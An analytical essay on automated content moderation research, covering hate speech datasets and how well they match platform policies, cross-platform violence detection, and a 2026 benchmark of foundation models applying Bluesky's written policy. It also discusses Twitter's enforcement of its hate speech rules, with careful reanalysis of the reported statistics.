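Training data for detecting hate speech and offensive language was available early. Arora and colleagues draw on Bertie Vidgen and Leon Derczynski's catalogue of 64 datasets for training abusive language detectors. About half contained only English, and Twitter was the main source. Most of the datasets had fewer than 50,000 posts, and half had fewer than 5,000.

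One of the most widely used datasets, which Thomas Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, has more than 24,000 English tweets labelled as hate speech, other offensive language or neither. The Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public competition in 2018, used almost 160,000 Wikipedia comments and six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A detector trained on one of these datasets cannot simply be tested on the other, because "offensive" and "toxic" do not cover the same posts.

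The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) made labelling somewhat more consistent in 2019. Its 14,000 English tweets have up to three labels each. The first records whether a tweet is offensive. Offensive tweets get a second label for whether they have a target or are just swearing, and those with a target get a third for whether it is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. The third label therefore has the fewest examples. A later collection of nine million tweets, labelled largely by software, improved results for that label in particular. Researchers have also used the scheme for Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish.

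Under OLID, a tweet that calls all supporters of a political party idiots is offensive, targeted, and aimed at a group. Arora et al. remark that an offensive message against a group is likely to be hate speech. But Facebook's hate speech policy protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race, disability and gender, and party membership is not one of them. A detector could therefore predict all three OLID labels correctly and still be wrong about whether the tweet breaks that policy.

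In *HATEPRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) looked at how often dataset creators consider such rules. They chose 38 papers that introduced hate speech text datasets between 2017 and 2023, in 20 languages. They favoured highly cited papers from leading conferences, but included most or all of the existing papers for languages with few datasets. They then answered 34 questions about each paper, including whether it mentioned alignment with the hate speech rules of the platform the posts came from.

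Only three of the 38 papers (8%) referred to the platform's rules, while 16% had checked their definition of hate speech against national law and 66% gave a clear definition. Rizwan et al. write that 8% of the papers "align" with the platforms' regulations, but this overstates the result because they did not compare the labels with the rules. A dataset can fit a policy that its paper never mentions, and annotators can misapply a policy that the paper cites. Telegram, WhatsApp, TikTok and Gab had no strict definition of hate speech in their rules, so datasets from those platforms had little to align with.

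The figure still helps explain how a topic can have over a thousand papers while platforms lack a suitable detector. Many of these papers improve results on existing datasets, whose labels may not match any platform's rule. More than half of the studies that Rizwan and colleagues examined used data from X, whereas YouTube, Instagram, Reddit and WhatsApp each appeared in fewer than 10%. BG Mamma, a Bulgarian parenting forum, is one of the survey's 42 platforms and counts towards the coverage of hate speech, but none of the 38 dataset papers covers Bulgarian.

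The posts in a dataset are also a biased sample. As Arora and colleagues note, platforms often delete violations before researchers can collect them, so a dataset may consist largely of what moderators missed or chose to allow. The training data is then most likely to lack the clearest violations, which a platform would most want to catch automatically.

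## Building detectors that follow a platform's rules

Arora and colleagues list several problems besides the shortage of papers on some topics. Policies are vague and keep changing, meaning depends on context, and violating posts disappear before researchers can collect them. Text and images combine to mean things that neither means alone. Most datasets are small and cover one kind of harm, and users have little part in designing the systems used to moderate their posts. More papers on neglected topics would not remove these obstacles, so anyone who builds a detector has to decide how to deal with them.

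### Rules and context

Facebook's hate speech policy sorts violations into tiers, with Tier 1 covering the speech Facebook considers most harmful. A detector that returns only "hate speech" or "not hate speech" doesn't identify the tier, so moderators cannot use its output to deal with the worst posts first. Training on the tiers would make the detector more useful, but the builder would need examples of each tier and would have to relabel them whenever the company changed the policy, as Meta did in January 2025.

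According to Arora and colleagues, the models of the time did not explicitly encode context such as reclaimed slurs and national law. Today's general language models have learned a good deal of this context from their training text. But a detector that receives only the post still lacks information about who wrote it and which country the reader is in.

Rules that depend on intent are also hard for a detector to apply. Bluesky's guidelines prohibit graphic violence shared to shock or intimidate, but they protect journalism, so the same photograph of a corpse can break the rules in one post and be acceptable in another. The builder can give the detector more evidence of intent, such as the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier posts, but this costs more and intrudes further on users' privacy. Alternatively, the builder can leave these cases to human moderators.

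### Finding training data

A moderated site may leave researchers few violating posts to collect. For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), Chen, Beland and colleagues took about 10,000 posts each from Reddit's political forums, the microblogging site Parler and incels.is, a misogynistic forum for self-described "involuntary celibates". Three people judged whether each post was violent, which mostly meant a threat. They found 158 violent posts on Parler, 73 on incels.is and only 12 on Reddit, the only one of the three sites that enforces a ban on violence. Moderation may explain Reddit's low count, but its users may also make fewer threats, and researchers cannot separate the two explanations without the deleted posts.

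Platforms can ease the shortage by borrowing data from another platform. Chen and colleagues trained a simple word-counting model on their posts and tested it on an older dataset of threats in YouTube comments, where it was right 72.3% of the time. When they trained on the YouTube comments and tested on their posts, it was right 68.0% of the time. They suggest that platforms may not need to build their own datasets from scratch.

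These tests used equal numbers of violent and harmless posts, but only 0.8% of the 30,000 posts were violent. At that rate, if the model still classified 72.3% of each kind correctly, it would flag about 47 harmless posts for every violent one. The two datasets also follow different rules. Unlike the YouTube dataset, Chen and colleagues' dataset excludes posts that merely report an attack.

A dataset can also cover several neglected topics at once. Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, cite the survey as evidence of the lack of research on sexual content and illicit substances. Their dataset, X-Sensitive, has 8,000 tweets labelled for conflictual language, profanity, sexually explicit material, drugs, self-harm and spam. They derived these categories from several platforms' guidelines and had annotators check every tweet for all of them.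 Models they fine-tuned (trained further) on this data outperformed the off-the-shelf models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 10–15%. Model size mattered less, since a model with 355 million parameters came within about 2% of the best, which had 8 billion.

Even this dataset has few examples of the neglected topics. Self-harm accounts for 3.0% of the tweets, or about 240 across training and testing, and drugs and spam account for little more. Annotators also disagreed so often about whether an attack was hate speech that the team merged hate speech with other conflictual language. A detector trained on the merged category cannot apply a rule like Facebook's, which depends on whether the target belongs to a protected group.

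X-Sensitive had 523 annotators, and the younger and non-binary ones tended to flag more tweets. Arora and colleagues want users to help design moderation because norms differ between communities and cultures. X-Sensitive's annotators had a say in the labels, but the researchers chose the categories.

The survey proposes that platforms address the lack of data by developing ways to share it that preserve privacy. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give researchers access. Qualifying researchers can request publicly accessible data, and since October 2025 those vetted by a national regulator can apply for internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. Enforcement has begun slowly, with the Commission issuing its first fine under the act in December 2025. It fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including the duty to give researchers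 access to data.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, still describe researchers' access to data as shrinking. They studied tweets from September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners, because researchers had sustained access to its public data at the time.

### Giving a model the written policy

Three of the six predictions in the 2021 preprint were that research would move toward categories tied to the clauses of a policy, explanations for decisions, and models that adapt to new rules without retraining. General-purpose models have made all three possible, at least in principle. A platform that gives a general model its written policy can edit that text when the rules change, instead of relabeling posts and retraining the model as older detectors require.

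How well this works is the subject of *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, published in September 2026. Its researchers built ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and images, in four groups of 1,000:

- random posts, to show how well a system finds rare violations in ordinary traffic
- posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones
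- posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities, to test for false alarms

Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled disagreements. They considered 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 83.7% of the labelled ones, 34.6% of the lookalikes and none of the organisations' posts.

The models received one of four prompts. The shortest contained only the names and definitions of the labels, in 242 words. The others added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules on what each label includes and excludes, or both. The version with both had 3,014 words. Meta's policy has 26,298 words, so Bluesky is a fairly easy case.

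The table shows results on the random posts. Every system received Bluesky's policy unless the table says otherwise.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open weights) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, open weights) | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, safety model) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
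| Llama Guard 4 with its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The paper's headline result is that the best model has an F1 of 0.60, nearly three times the 0.22 of Bluesky's own system. But the paper also reports that Bluesky had flagged six of the random posts (0.6%), while the annotators judged 27 unsafe. Singh and colleagues calculated a recall of 0.22 from the same counts. If all six flags were correct, Bluesky's F1 would be 0.36.

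The lower figure seems to come from a smaller set of posts. The appendix gives the share of unsafe posts as 2.4% instead of 2.7%, and the results for the models list Bluesky's flagging rate as 0.3%. These percentages, and those for the other systems, fit a set of 988 posts with 24 unsafe ones, three of which Bluesky had flagged, which gives a recall of 3/24 = 0.125 and an F1 of 0.22. Apparently 12 posts were dropped from the comparison, including three unsafe posts that Bluesky had flagged. The paper does not explain the difference.

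On the same reconstruction, Gemini flagged 29 posts, 16 of them correctly, and missed eight violations. If the three lost violations were restored and Gemini raised no extra false alarms, its F1 would be between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on how many of the three it caught. That is still clearly ahead of Bluesky's 0.36, but by less than a factor of two. Because there are so few unsafe posts, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall is wide, from about 0.47 to 0.82. The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Gemma 4 found 16 violations too, and scored lower because it raised nine more false alarms.

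The results for the larger groups of posts are firmer evidence. The two Google models and GPT-5.6 had F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.83 on the lookalike posts, which by definition were posts Bluesky had missed. None of the three models flagged any of the organisations' posts.

### Rules, past decisions and safety models

Detailed rules improved the results more consistently than reasons did. With only the label definitions, models flagged far too much content. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Vague policies are therefore a problem for this method too, because a model needs the same exceptions and borderline cases that a human moderator would.

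Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had to write part of the detailed policy themselves. For labels that software applies, they had an AI model rewrite the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier behind Bluesky's system, as policy points. For rude, intolerant and threatening posts, they drew on phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. The experiment shows that detailed rules help, but a company's published policy may not contain them.

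A platform could instead show the model its past decisions. The researchers tried this with ten typical posts for each label and ten safe ones. Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy, but the cost of processing the whole benchmark rose from $41 to $113 for Gemini and from $63 to $2,001 for GPT-5.6. Choosing the past decisions most similar to each new post worked worse. Averaged over ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 28.7% with similar examples and 13.6% with typical ones. Many of the extra errors were harmless posts that the models labeled as rude.

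Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to find unsafe prompts and AI outputs, did poorly even when given Bluesky's policy in place of its own categories. It often missed insults and nudity that Bluesky labels. The researchers conclude that training a model on one fixed set of categories makes it hard to adapt to another policy. This seems plausible, but model size may also matter. Shieldstral, a newer safety model designed to accept any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts. It has 3 billion parameters, compared with 24 billion for the general model they tested it against.

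Cost is no longer an obvious barrier. At Gemini's price of about one cent per post, checking the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected over ten months would cost roughly $12 million. Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute on one graphics processor, so some 53 processors could keep up with average traffic. Traffic peaks would require more processors, and videos would add to the processing.

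### What a written policy leaves open

Two models can apply the same rule differently. One post in the benchmark said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, labelled it safe and cited the allowance for provocative political opinion. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in such disagreements, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.27. A clearer policy could settle some of these cases, but someone at the platform would first have to decide how to treat them.

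The preprint also predicted that models would provide explanations, which deserve some caution. The researchers asked for a justification and supporting quotations only after the model had given its label. A moderator can check whether the quoted rule fits the post, but the explanation may not show what led the model to its decision.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* also leaves several of the survey's obstacles untested. Annotators and models saw each post without the conversation around it. The posts combine text and images, but annotators marked a post unsafe if either the text or the image broke a rule by itself. This doesn't test the harder case in the survey, where a harmless caption and a harmless picture become abusive together. The researchers didn't change the policy and measure whether the models followed the new version, so the prediction about adapting without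 retraining is only partly confirmed.

### Missing tools or platforms' choices

Better detectors help only if platforms act on what the detectors find. Tonneau and colleagues studied both detection and enforcement for hate speech on Twitter. From all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022, they sampled 540,000 original tweets from eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy at the time. Five months later, the team checked which tweets were still online.

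Among 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages, 706 were hateful, or 0.29%. Only 20.4% of these had disappeared, which may overstate enforcement because users also delete their own tweets. Account suspensions, which only the platform can impose, accounted for 8.6%. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted hateful tweets and 8.2% of other users. Tweets calling for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, but there were only 60 of them, so the test could detect only a large difference.

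By contrast, 56% of scam tweets and 50% of adult tweets were gone, mostly because Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted them. This suggests that Twitter relied on more than the content of individual tweets. The survey found over a thousand papers on hate speech, but this research evidently did not lead to strong enforcement. Twitter changed owners during the five months, but the previous moderation team had about a month to act before then.

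The team then tested whether software could have done better. No detector combined high precision with high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, given a definition of hate speech, found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged many harmless ones. The hardest tweets to classify were those that were offensive without attacking a protected group and those that quoted hate speech to discuss it.

The detectors were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that a detector scored highest. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, reviewers who read the top 3,200 would find about 145 of them, or one in every 22 they read. The ranking is far too imprecise for automatic removal but could save human reviewers a lot of time.

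Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system. Software ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes), and reviewers worked down the list. Each reviewer read 100 tweets an hour, and three people checked every tweet. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, the system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages with staffing figures. Preventing 80% would cost about 1.3% of annual revenue for English and $21 million for German. By comparison, the maximum fines were 10% of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act and €50 million under the German law of the time.

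Reducing engagement with hateful tweets is easier than reducing their number, because 11% of them received 80% of the early engagement and two thirds received none. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets in the eight languages would cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80% of the engagement. The simulation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, and it counts engagement from the first ten minutes as preventable even though the ranking depends on it. The comparison with fines is even weaker, because a company weighs the fine it expects, not the maximum. Twitter removed 16.2% of hateful German tweets, a share no higher than in languages without a comparable law.

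The paper concludes that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, "not technical limits". The evidence supports the claim about resources better than the claim about technical limits. Twitter left up even explicit calls for violence and could have used existing detectors to direct its reviewers. But the number of reviewers a platform needs depends on how good its detectors are. Arabic would have required at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar results, partly because of its volume and partly because detection was worse.

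This narrows the survey's claim that research does not produce the tools platforms need to automate moderation. For hate speech, the claim holds if automation means removing posts without human review, since neither the older detectors nor GPT-5.1 was accurate enough for that. The claim is much less convincing if a tool only has to help people find violations to be useful. Twitter had the revenue to hire reviewers, but many of the survey's 42 platforms are small forums that don't have it. A cheap, accurate detector could help them more.
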